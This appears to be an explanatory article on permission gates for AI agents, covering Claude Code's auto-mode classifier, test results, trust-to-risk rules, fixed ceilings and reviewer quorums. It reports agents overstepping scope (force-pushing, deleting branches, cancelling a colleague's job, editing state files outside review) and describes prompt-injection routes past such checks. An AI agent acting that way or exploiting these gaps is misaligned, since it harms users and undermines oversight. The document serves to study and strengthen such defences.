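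### Keeping the agent's arguments out

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions (a file called CLAUDE.md) and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's reasoning or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic documents these inputs for checks that Claude Code itself sends, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now do the review.

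An agent may sincerely believe that a branch is its own, or that the user approved a deletion earlier. Anthropic was concerned that the agent could persuade the classifier to agree, so the agent's prose is removed from the classifier's input. That input is then the same whether the agent is confident or doubtful, as long as it makes the same calls. This is close to a strict separation of belief from permission. The large exception is that the classifier forms its own belief about what the user meant, and that belief decides whether the call runs.

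Anthropic hides tool results from the classifier mainly to prevent prompt injection. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside website for "validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier never receives the file, so the file can't influence it directly. It receives only the agent's request to send the passwords there, something the user never asked for.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on cases of overreach when it received the agent's messages and the tool results as well. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

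Hiding the results also keeps useful facts from the classifier. If the user never mentioned job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that identifier or made it up. Anthropic has since restored a few facts in a controlled form. For example, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved code changes before a command that could discard them, and reports them to the classifier. Such a report, like the true-or-false answers in FIDES, leaves an attacker little room to insert instructions.

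Delegation needs a separate check because a sub-agent's "user" is the agent that gave it the job, so everything in its instructions looks authorized. The classifier therefore reviews the job before the agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still in the transcript.

### Two vague requests

Anthropic adapted two examples from its log of incidents. In one, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code, and it can exist on the user's computer, on a shared server or both. The agent lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern that matches the old ones and issues a command to delete them.

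The command is related to the request, but the classifier must decide whether the user authorized it. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and the agent chose the server and the pattern. The deletion is hard to undo, and the user may have meant only the local branches, so the classifier should block the command. If the user then names the branches to delete from the server, the deletion can go ahead.

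In the other example, a user says "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent queries the cluster, picks the job with the closest name and tries to delete it. The classifier receives the user's message and a command containing the job's identifier, but not the list the agent chose from. The job might belong to a colleague, so the classifier should block this command too. It would receive the same input if the list showed that the user had only one job, so it may also block a correct cancellation.

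### Missed consent in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's results from March 2026 cover the two stages separately. The first row gives the share of harmless calls the classifier blocked. The other rows give the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it let through.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked |
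| 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage made auto mode practical by cutting false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 calls. But in the real cases of overreach, the first stage had flagged about three in five of the actions that got through, and the second stage had released them.

The 17% is a rough estimate. If it means 9 of the 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

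In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the agent force-pushed. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic writes that the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" and doesn't check whether the consent covers everything the action would affect. Changing the classifier's instructions did not produce a fix that was worth its drawbacks.

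In the notation of Abadi and colleagues, the classifier has good evidence for "User says clean up" and concludes "User says force-push". It treats evidence about what the user wants as permission for an action the user never decided on, which is the mistake auto mode was supposed to catch in the agent.

A message from the user strongly affects the verdict. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, put instructions for particular calls in the user's message, and auto mode allowed every call presented to it. That's reasonable if the user wrote the instructions, but not if the instructions were in text the user pasted.

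### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for work on software infrastructure. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload and don't think the two figures contradict each other.

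Part of the difference comes from actions that the classifier never reviewed, which made up 36.8% of the total. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state, and the classifier does not review edits inside the project. In clean-up tasks, where this happened most, the miss rate was 92.9%. Allowing these edits without review is safe only if no file in the project controls something important outside it.

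Even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) help explain why in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 tasks with three coding agents in their automatic modes: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Of the agents' 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results.

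One request, for example, was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. No classifier can apply an unstated restriction, but this one could still have treated the vagueness as a reason to block, as Anthropic instructs it to.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to specify what the agent was allowed to change, and had each product's checker judge the same actions again.

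| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | Authorized actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 reruns with the extra sentence. A stronger checking model helped much less. It didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, replacing Sonnet 5 with Opus 5.5 reduced misses from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but only because Opus refused all the second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

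These extra sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would often write worse ones, or none. Agents tend to fill such gaps by guessing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs on a benchmark of underspecified requests crossed at least one boundary.

Yang and colleagues also measured what a checker loses when it can't read tool results. They gave nine models the same information and instructions. When the scope was stated, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations, because the command contained only an identifier. Showing them the earlier tool results reduced the miss rate to 4%. Without a stated scope, tool results didn't reduce misses across all the tasks, because knowing that a job belongs to a colleague helps only if somebody has said whose jobs the agent may cancel. The test put no hostile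 text in the checkers' input, so it doesn't measure how much protection Anthropic would give up by showing its classifier tool results.

### Are people better at this?

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

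They blocked the command 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply the following breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

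The gap is too large to dismiss, but the test put people at a disadvantage because they were working in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at risk. A developer protecting a live database might look more carefully. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the people or the model blocked in this study, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

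Data from real sessions support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

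Many users would not have reviewed actions carefully without auto mode, since a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. Users do push back on plans. They rejected 39% of those Claude proposed before starting work, although some of them probably just wanted a different plan. A plan lets users set the scope of the job, which made a large difference in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

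### Prompt injection and the comparison with Codex

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would cause irreversible harm outside a test, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud.

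| Agent | Automatic review | Checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The 0% is very weak evidence of how well auto mode's classifier works. With checks off, 0.09% of attempts succeeded, or about 2 in 2,160, so the Claude models were already resisting nearly all of the attacks. The Codex figures are more informative about automatic review, which stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

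The attackers had optimized their text against an older Claude model and did not adapt it to the agents in the test. Ten runs of one scenario also provide less evidence than ten different scenarios. Even zero successes in 72 independent scenarios would be compatible with a true rate of about 4%. The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so it left out safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

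The two products have different defaults. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections they can reach. Its reviewer, Auto-review, considers only requests to go beyond those limits. In an internal example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the feature changes who reviews these requests but not the sandbox's limits.

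Codex's reviewer also gets more information, including shortened tool results, and it can run read-only queries. In OpenAI's tests it caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. That figure isn't comparable to auto mode's 83%, because Anthropic used real cases.

The reviewer rates both how clearly the user authorized an action and how risky it is. In one run with the scope stated, Yang and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 16 of the 30 out-of-scope actions it had rated as poorly authorized and medium-risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. AIRGuard's one-way rule for risk estimates would forbid this.

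### Willison's objection

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, objected to auto mode when it came out. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), he argues that AI-based protections are "non-deterministic by nature" and asks for a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict files and network connections.

The tests by Yang and colleagues support the first point. Across three rounds with the same 24 out-of-scope actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, then 10, then 16. Errors also add up. If a gate misses each dangerous action with probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability that at least one of n gets through is

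1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.17, the probability of at least one miss exceeds one half by the fourth dangerous action. Such actions are rare in ordinary work, but an attacker can keep trying.

After the August results, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But the classifier had still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger defeated auto mode, as Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Both recommend running agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials within reach.

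A sandbox that lets the agent connect to the shared code server can't distinguish an old branch that the user wanted to delete from one that a colleague still needs. Fixed permission rules have similar limits. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that people write in CLAUDE.md with Claude Code's built-in controls. An automated count found a matching control for only 16.6% of the rules, and checks by human annotators suggest that even this is too high. For example, no permission pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", because it would have to inspect the contents of the files.

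The classifier and a sandbox work well together. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. The classifier makes failures less likely, while a sandbox limits the damage regardless of any model's output. A sandbox also relieves approval fatigue. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. It is a separate feature that users can combine with auto mode.

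The evidence is good enough to prefer the classifier to a tired person clicking "approve", but not to make it the only barrier between an agent and a production database.

### Paying a bill in auto mode

Suppose the finance manager asks the company's payment agent to pay the electricity bill, and a classifier like auto mode's reviews the agent's transfers. If the current account is short and the agent tries to move money from the reserve fund, the classifier has a good chance of blocking the transfer, because the manager didn't ask for it. Anthropic tuned auto mode to catch this kind of overreach. The classifier may also block an agent that tries to use a key it found for itself, as the agent at PocketOS did.

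A note in the invoice can still change the account number in the proposed transfer. The classifier receives the manager's request and the transfer, but not the invoice, so it can't tell whether the number belongs to the supplier or the attacker. It also doesn't receive the ledger, which would show that the company paid the same bill last week. If three reviewing agents have confirmed an account from an outdated supplier file, the classifier can't check that file either.

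A trainee's request counts as the user's consent unless the company's rules say otherwise. A hundred correct payments don't change those rules, but the classifier may treat the manager's approval of one payment as consent to a similar one. The classifier could detect twenty payments of 490 euros, because the transcript includes earlier tool calls. To stop them reliably, the company would need software that adds up the payments and enforces a limit on the total.

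## Permission that grows with a good record or high confidence

A company whose payment agent has made a hundred correct payments may want to let it make larger ones. Managers extend new employees' authority in the same way, and practical guidance on AI agents often recommends it too. Researchers disagree about whether software should be able to widen an agent's permission because of its record or its confidence.

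*SoK*, the survey of trust and authorization, proposes permitting an action when trust is high enough compared with risk. Zhang and Zhang let evidence adjust the agent's permission, but only below a ceiling that evidence cannot move. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) lets low confidence restrict an agent but never lets high confidence replace a required check.

### One refund under three rules

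The survey's rule allows an action if

(T_B × T_I) / R ≥ θ

Here T_B is trust in the agent's beliefs, T_I is trust in its intended action, R is the risk and θ is a threshold. T_B is the product of scores for source reliability, the model's certainty and the consistency of its answers. T_I is the product of scores for the tool and for the safety of the data it returns. R is the highest of three scores, for confidentiality, irreversibility and how far the damage could spread. The user decides cases that fall in a middle band just below the threshold.

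Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund of 350 euros. The following figures are only an illustration. The risk is 0.6 and the threshold is 1.2. The agent is not very sure of the facts, so the trust scores are 0.7 and 0.8:

0.7 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 0.93

The gate refuses the refund. The agent then rereads the message, reaches the same conclusion several times and reports greater certainty. It also adds a note to its log that similar refunds have caused no trouble. If this evidence raises both scores to 0.95, the result is

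0.95 × 0.95 / 0.6 = 1.50

The gate now allows the refund, although nobody has learned anything new about the parcel.

Under Zhang and Zhang's rule, the shop first fixes a ceiling B, which might cover refunds of up to 200 euros to the card that paid. The agent starts with an active limit of 50 euros. Its new evidence may lead the software to propose a limit of 400 euros, but the gate applies

P = P_proposed ∩ B

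and the active limit becomes 200 euros. The gate still refuses the refund. A refund of 150 euros would now go through, even if the evidence was worthless.

Under Zabolotnii's rule, the shop might require a record from the courier. Until that record arrives, the check has no result, which counts as a failure.

| Rule | Before the agent's new evidence | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-to-risk ratio | 0.93, refused | 1.50, allowed |
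| Ceiling of 200 euros | Refused | Refused |
| Courier's record required | Refused | Refused until the record arrives |

The ratio is stricter than this example may make it seem. For this refund, the product of the scores has to reach 0.72. If no score can exceed 1, any single score below 0.72 blocks the refund regardless of the others, and actions with a risk above 0.83 can never pass a threshold of 1.2. This does limit the agent, but the limit comes from somebody's estimate of risk, not from a decision by the account holder.

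The ratio also handles some attacks well. In one of the survey's case studies, hidden text in an advertisement tells a phone's agent to transfer money. The survey gives unverified web content a reliability of 0.1, and the final ratio is only 0.027. These scores are assumptions, not measurements. The phone asks the user to confirm the transfer, although the survey's own rule for such a low ratio is to block it. The survey also lists faked certainty as an unsolved problem, since an attacker who can make a model appear certain can raise the ratio.

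### Why the ceiling holds

Zhang and Zhang prove that no evidence can take an agent's effects beyond the ceiling. Let Req(a) be the set of effects that the gate attributes to a requested action a, and Eff(S, a) the effects that a really has when the system is in state S. The proof needs four assumptions:

- *Complete mediation*: every protected effect comes from an action that the gate has admitted.
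- *Requests that cover their real effects*: Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) for every admitted action.
- *Narrowing delegation*: an agent can pass on only permissions that lie within its own.
- *A gate the agent cannot alter*: this includes the stored grants as well as the code.

The gate admits an action only if Req(a) ⊆ P. Since P is the intersection of some proposal with B, it lies inside B. Therefore

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

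A sub-agent's permission lies inside that of the agent above it, and so on up to the original grant, so the effect of a sub-agent's action is also inside B. Complete mediation extends the result to every protected effect. The longer version of the theorem also requires each action to have a single grant that justifies it, because otherwise two narrow grants could together permit something that neither allows.

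The second assumption is probably the hardest to meet. In one of Zhang and Zhang's constructed examples, a coding agent may run tests but not use the network. Somebody adds a network service without updating the gate, and the test program starts sending its output there. The gate classifies each run as a local test and admits it, so the agent can send out data any number of times.

The theorem also shows that a good record gives little protection against an attacker. If the agent can produce the evidence that raises its limit from 50 to 200 euros, the shop can only guarantee a limit of 200 euros, even on the first day. A lower current limit can still reduce losses from honest mistakes. A tighter guarantee requires at least one condition for the increase that the agent cannot control, such as a manager's signature or an evaluation that the agent cannot run on itself.

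Some schemes raise the ceiling itself in stages as the agent performs well. Their guaranteed limit is the highest stage the agent can reach through its own conduct, even while it is on the lowest stage. Zhang and Zhang also recommend that unused permissions expire, because otherwise the active permission tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. Expiry does not lower the guaranteed limit, though, because the agent can earn the permissions back in the same way.

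### Confidence as a veto

In Zabolotnii's design, the gate allows an action only if every mandatory check passes. These checks include whether the action is within bounds, whether the information is current, and whether a qualified reviewer is available when the policy requires one. A high score on one check cannot make up for a failure on another. Similarly, if the model's estimate of what the user wants is uncertain, Zhu and Wang's system can only ask for clarification, prepare a draft or refuse.

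The main alternative is to add up warning signals and refuse an action when the total reaches a threshold τ:

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ ≥ τ

Each m is a warning signal, and the matching w is its weight. Zabolotnii found this rule in a software vendor's introductory example, with a threshold of 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's password scores only 0.38 if the other signals are zero, so the rule lets it through.

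Zabolotnii compared the two rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. Half contained a fault, and the rest were harmless counterparts. The sum, with the vendor's threshold and weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked and all 24 that needed human review. The separate checks let through 7 of the 87 faulty changes at first, and none after Zabolotnii fixed the gaps these cases had exposed.

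The weighted sum made the same decisions as the separate checks once Zabolotnii chose its weights and threshold τ with hindsight. Suppose each signal is either 0 or 1, where 1 is a warning. Suppose also that the separate checks refuse on any warning, and that each signal is the only warning in at least one case. If τ is no greater than the smallest weight, any single warning triggers a refusal, so the two rules agree. If τ is greater than some weight, the sum allows a case with only that warning, but the checks refuse it. The sum is therefore equivalent to the checks only when good results cannot offset a bad one.

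Neither rule can make up for a missing detector. Zabolotnii had another company's model write 124 new cases without access to the checks, and both rules let through the same 35 of 79 faulty changes. After Zabolotnii corrected two flaws in the test and set aside cases that the detectors were never meant to catch, 16 of 62 faulty changes still got through. In the refund example, the courier's record can expose a false claim that a parcel never arrived, but it won't help if the customer returns an empty box.

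Scores are also vulnerable when they depend on text that an attacker can write. Zabolotnii cites a research system in which a model rated the danger of each tool call, and any call rated 3 or higher out of 10 was held for a person to review. Adding a fake user message reduced the average rating of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs, the rating fell below 3, so the call would not have been held. A required check is safer only if its answer comes from a source the attacker can't write to.

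### Predicting an action and refusing it

*SoK* argues that fixed permissions are bound to fail because nobody can predict what an agent will do. The proof assumes that a program V can determine, for any agent, whether the agent will ever break a given set of permissions. For any program M and input w, we can build an agent with instructions to simulate M on w and to delete the root directory if and only if M eventually stops. V's answer for this agent would show whether M stops. No procedure can determine that for every program, so V cannot exist.

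The proof is sound for idealized agents with unlimited time and memory, but a gate doesn't need V. The agent proposes deleting the root directory if and only if M stops, and the gate then blocks the deletion because it is outside B. The gate needs no information about M to do this. It can be undecidable whether an agent will ever attempt an action, even when it is easy to check whether the action is on a list.

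The survey extends the argument to gates that use the current context. A harmless command that lists files may be the first step toward a command that deletes them all, but a gate can allow the first and refuse the second. The argument is stronger when every step is permitted and only the combination does harm, as when an agent reads a secret file and then sends a message. But the survey's own ratio is also applied to one action at a time, so undecidability is no reason to prefer the ratio to a fixed ceiling.

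Undecidability makes it harder to satisfy the ceiling theorem's second assumption. If an agent asks to run a script, no general method can work out everything the script will do. Zhang and Zhang's gate therefore treats the script as capable of anything its surroundings allow, and refuses it if any of those effects would be outside B. This is safe, but it also blocks harmless scripts, which is a serious drawback for a coding agent and a minor one for an agent whose only powerful tool issues refunds.

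### The case for adjustable permission

The survey argues more convincingly that fixed limits are a poor fit. If the shop sets its refund ceiling at 50 euros, employees have to handle most complaints themselves. A ceiling of 500 euros saves them that work but exposes the shop to much larger mistakes. Risk can also change during a task, as when an agent that has worked reliably all morning opens a hostile email. The survey is right that such an agent shouldn't keep all its permissions.

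Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, provides some evidence that adjusting permission can help. Dixon simulated an investment firm that has an AI's recommendation and one from an established model. The firm acts on a mixture of the two:

decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × established recommendation

The weight α, between 0 and 1, represents the AI's authority. Dixon's adaptive rule adjusts α using estimates of market conditions, the AI's tested reliability and the likely cost of a mistake. A change in the AI's reported confidence alone does not change α.

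Dixon compared this rule with five simpler ones, including a fixed α and a rule based on reported confidence. The score adds points for useful AI advice and subtracts points for giving the AI authority when risk is high.

| Quality of the simulated AI | Adaptive rule | Best of the five simpler rules |
|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | −0.0022 | −0.0016 |
| Unstable | 0.0482 | 0.0389 |
| Improving | 0.0557 | 0.0077 |
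| High | 0.0472 | −0.0042 |

The adaptive rule performed best whenever the AI was useful. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly fell back on the established model did slightly better. A rule based only on the AI's past reliability tied with the fixed weight for the worst average rank on this score, which is a reason not to rely on a good record alone.

Dixon designed the adaptive rule to balance the same kinds of benefits and penalties that the score measures, so the comparison favours it. Its average rank on risk-adjusted investment returns was no better than the confidence rule's. In separate simulations where the AI became unreliable, the adaptive rule's caution limited the largest fall in the portfolio's value to 12.5%, compared with 34.8% when the firm simply followed the AI. With a perfect AI, the same caution reduced annual returns from 8.9% to 6.1%.

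In Dixon's design, both recommendations must also come from a set of decisions that the firm has approved, and any mixture of them stays within that set. The simulation therefore supports adjusting permission within a fixed limit, but not raising that limit because of good performance. The design is also harder to apply to all-or-nothing actions, such as deleting a database, because there is no intermediate action to choose.

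Software that frequently adjusts an agent's permissions also has to determine when to restore the ones it has removed. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) studies a policy in which the threshold for raising an agent's level of authority differs from the threshold for lowering it. Under such a policy, two agents in the same condition can have different permissions because of their histories. An administrator may find this difficult to explain, even if the policy is working as intended.

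### When the agent is no longer the same

A good record is evidence about the agent that earned it. If the shop replaces the model behind its refund agent, the record describes the old system. Zhang and Zhang therefore add a separate test of whether a grant remains valid after a change. When the user makes the grant, it lists the kinds of change after which it remains valid. Any other change suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is well within B.

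The table applies this test to the refund agent.

| What changes | Example | Why the old grant may no longer fit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider switches to a new model | The record shows how the old model behaved |
| Memory | The agent saves a rule from a customer's email | An outsider's text now affects later refunds |
| Tool | The refund tool starts using another payment service | The same call may have different effects |
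| Task phase | The agent moves from drafting refunds to sending them | Mistakes now cost money |

Zhang and Zhang also include the creation of sub-agents and changes to safeguards such as the sandbox. A grant could stay in force after some changes, such as an update to a model that the shop has already tested.

The change of phase is the easiest to miss, because the model, memory and tools all stay the same. A system that suspends grants only when the list of tools changes would not detect it, but suspending them whenever any stored data changes would constantly interrupt the agent over harmless changes.

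This test and the ceiling work independently. A new model may request only effects inside B and still not be the agent the user approved. If the grant permits a new tool that leads the agent to request effects outside B, the grant remains valid but the gate blocks those requests.

The gate can respond only to changes it detects, and a provider may update a model without telling anyone. Several permitted changes can also add up to a dangerous one. For example, adding a software package and then editing a configuration file might open a network connection that neither step would open alone. Zhang and Zhang regard this as the main open problem in their model, and they haven't measured how often any of these changes occur.

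Individual approvals can go out of date in the same way. Zabolotnii ties each approval to the versions of the information, rules and software that the reviewer considered. A gate that kept accepting old approvals and checks after these changed gave the wrong result in five of 18 hand-written test sequences.

### A trading agent whose limit fell and recovered

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that continuously adjusts an agent's permission up to a fixed limit. The paper distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the current situation. A report on how an agent traded in calm markets is still accurate when prices start to swing, but it no longer justifies letting the agent trade alone.

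Shajari tested this with a prototype trading agent and a simulated broker. The account holder capped orders at $30,000, and the policy initially let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market moved outside the conditions covered by the evidence, the software ended live trading, cut the limit to $1,000 and required human approval. It restored the earlier permission when the market returned to normal, and the agent stayed the same throughout.

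In another test, Shajari replaced the agent's model, and the software reduced the agent's permission because the evidence was about the old model. Changing the dashboard's colour theme did not affect the permission.

Shajari also tested an order that the system had approved before the agent's permission was cut. When the agent tried to use the approval afterwards, a local gateway refused the order before it reached the broker, because the software numbers each version of the agent's permission and the approval carried an old number. This check is useful for orders that wait in a queue, although the test presented the order directly to the gateway. The test didn't cover an order that had already left for an outside broker when the cut took effect.

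The most informative test applied two policies to the same evidence after a change in the market. A cautious policy reduced the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while a more tolerant one set the limit at $5,000 and let live trading continue. The difference came entirely from what somebody had decided to permit.

The tests don't show whether an agent can safely earn more permission. Shajari tested how permission recovers after a cut, but not how it grows from a lower starting level. The tests also left out permissions passed to other agents and evidence from the agent's own behaviour. They check that the software follows its rules in a few chosen situations, so they can't show whether those rules would prevent losses in a real market.

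### After a hundred correct payments

Suppose the company lets its payment agent pay only listed suppliers, with a ceiling of 500 euros per payment, and lets a good record raise the active limit from 100 euros to that ceiling. If the company used only the trust-to-risk ratio, with no ceiling, a hundred correct payments could help a 5,000-euro payment pass if its risk score was low enough. An attacker who controls the agent could make a hundred small payments correctly just to unlock larger ones, so the company should choose a ceiling it could tolerate on the agent's first day.

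The ceiling also stops the agent from moving money out of the reserve fund, however confident it is that the transfer would help. A trainee could still use the agent to pay a listed supplier, unless the company also checks who made the request.

If a note in an invoice supplies an attacker's account number, the ceiling blocks the payment because the account isn't on the list. The ratio may also block it, because text from outsiders gets a low reliability score. But a genuine invoice that arrives by email gets the same low score, so the ratio may block that payment too.

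A mandatory check against the ledger prevents the agent from paying last week's bill again, provided the ledger is correct. If the ledger wrongly lists the bill as unpaid, all three rules can still allow the payment. The ratio can also make a shared mistake worse. If three reviewing agents rely on the same outdated supplier file, their answers will be consistent, which raises the trust score.

An agent could make twenty payments of 490 euros without any of them exceeding the ceiling. The full version of Zhang and Zhang's grant can therefore also limit the number of protected actions. If the company allows five payments, the agent can spend at most 2,500 euros before someone has to issue a new grant. The company can check in advance that this would leave enough for wages.

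## Five reviewers and one stale data source: when agreement counts as approval

A company can require several agents to agree before an action takes effect, instead of relying on one agent's record or confidence. Suppose five reviewing agents vote on whether to delete a database replica, a copy that takes some of the load off the original. The deletion goes ahead if at least three approve, and they should approve only if nobody is using the replica. Three reviewers check the same monitoring service, which is showing old data. It lists no active queries, although three are running. Those three reviewers approve, so the company loses the replica even if the other two check elsewhere and vote against it.

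### How many faults it takes to carry the vote

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, measure this weakness with what they call the structural epistemic cut, or structural cut for short. It is the smallest number of faults that together reach enough reviewers to carry the vote. Let m be the number of approvals required and D(c) the set of reviewers that fault c can reach. The cut is the size of the smallest set of faults C for which

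|⋃ D(c)| ≥ m, taken over all c in C

Each reviewer has one possible private fault, such as misreading a number, so the cut cannot exceed m. In the replica example, the stale service reaches three reviewers and m is 3, so the cut is one fault. If all five reviewers had separate sources, the cut would be three faults.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if three approvals are still enough. The original three can still approve on their own, so the cut stays at 1. The company has to move some reviewers to another source or raise the threshold. If it requires four approvals, the three reviewers that rely on the stale service are one short, and the cut rises to 2.

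Using different models doesn't raise the cut either, because the stale data reaches all of them. When two approvals are required, three copies of one model reading three separate sources have a cut of 2, provided the list of faults leaves out flaws in the model itself. Including such a flaw lowers the cut to 1, because all three copies share it.

The cut therefore depends on how well the company knows its own systems. Two monitoring tools may look like separate sources even though both read the same database. Discovering a shared source can lower the cut but never raise it, so a company that misses one may think a vote is safer than it is. He and Yu propose a controller that works out after the vote which sources each reviewer used, treats unknown dependencies as shared, and refuses the action if the cut is too low. The controller can still get the cut wrong if its records are false or incomplete.

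### An illustration with invented error rates

The cut is a count of faults, not a probability. To see how much a shared source might matter, suppose that the deletion is unsafe and each reviewer independently approves it by mistake 10% of the time. The chance that at least three of five do so is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

Now suppose the monitoring service is stale 5% of the time, and that stale data always misleads the reviewers who use it. If three reviewers use the service, the chance of a wrong approval is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%. The table gives the same calculation for other arrangements.

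| Reviewers | Approvals needed | Reviewers using the service | Structural cut | Chance of wrong approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | None | 3 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5.8% |
| 15 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 22% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.0% |

Adding ten reviewers makes things much worse here, because each one could add a mistaken approval and only three approvals are needed. Requiring four approvals works best of the changes shown, but it also lets two mistaken reviewers block a safe deletion.

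### Tests with simulated reviewers and real models

He and Yu support the cut with proofs and with simulations in which reviewers err at preset rates. When two of three approvals were enough and the shared source was faulty, three copies of one simulated model approved 97.3% of unsafe actions, and three different simulated models approved 96.8%. Giving each copy of the same model a separate source reduced this to 6.7%. These figures confirm that the code matches the mathematics, but they are weak evidence about real models because He and Yu programmed how the reviewers would fail.

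He and Yu also prepared 120 tasks for testing real language models, 80 with an unsafe proposal and 40 with a safe one. The replica is one of the unsafe cases. Each task has three sets of evidence, and any one of them would be enough to decide correctly if it were accurate. In the unsafe tasks, one set is false. They ran no models on these tasks and left that to others.

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with real models on a different benchmark. Two checks had to approve an action, such as restarting a job or changing someone's access. The table shows how often both checks approved an unsafe action.

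| | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

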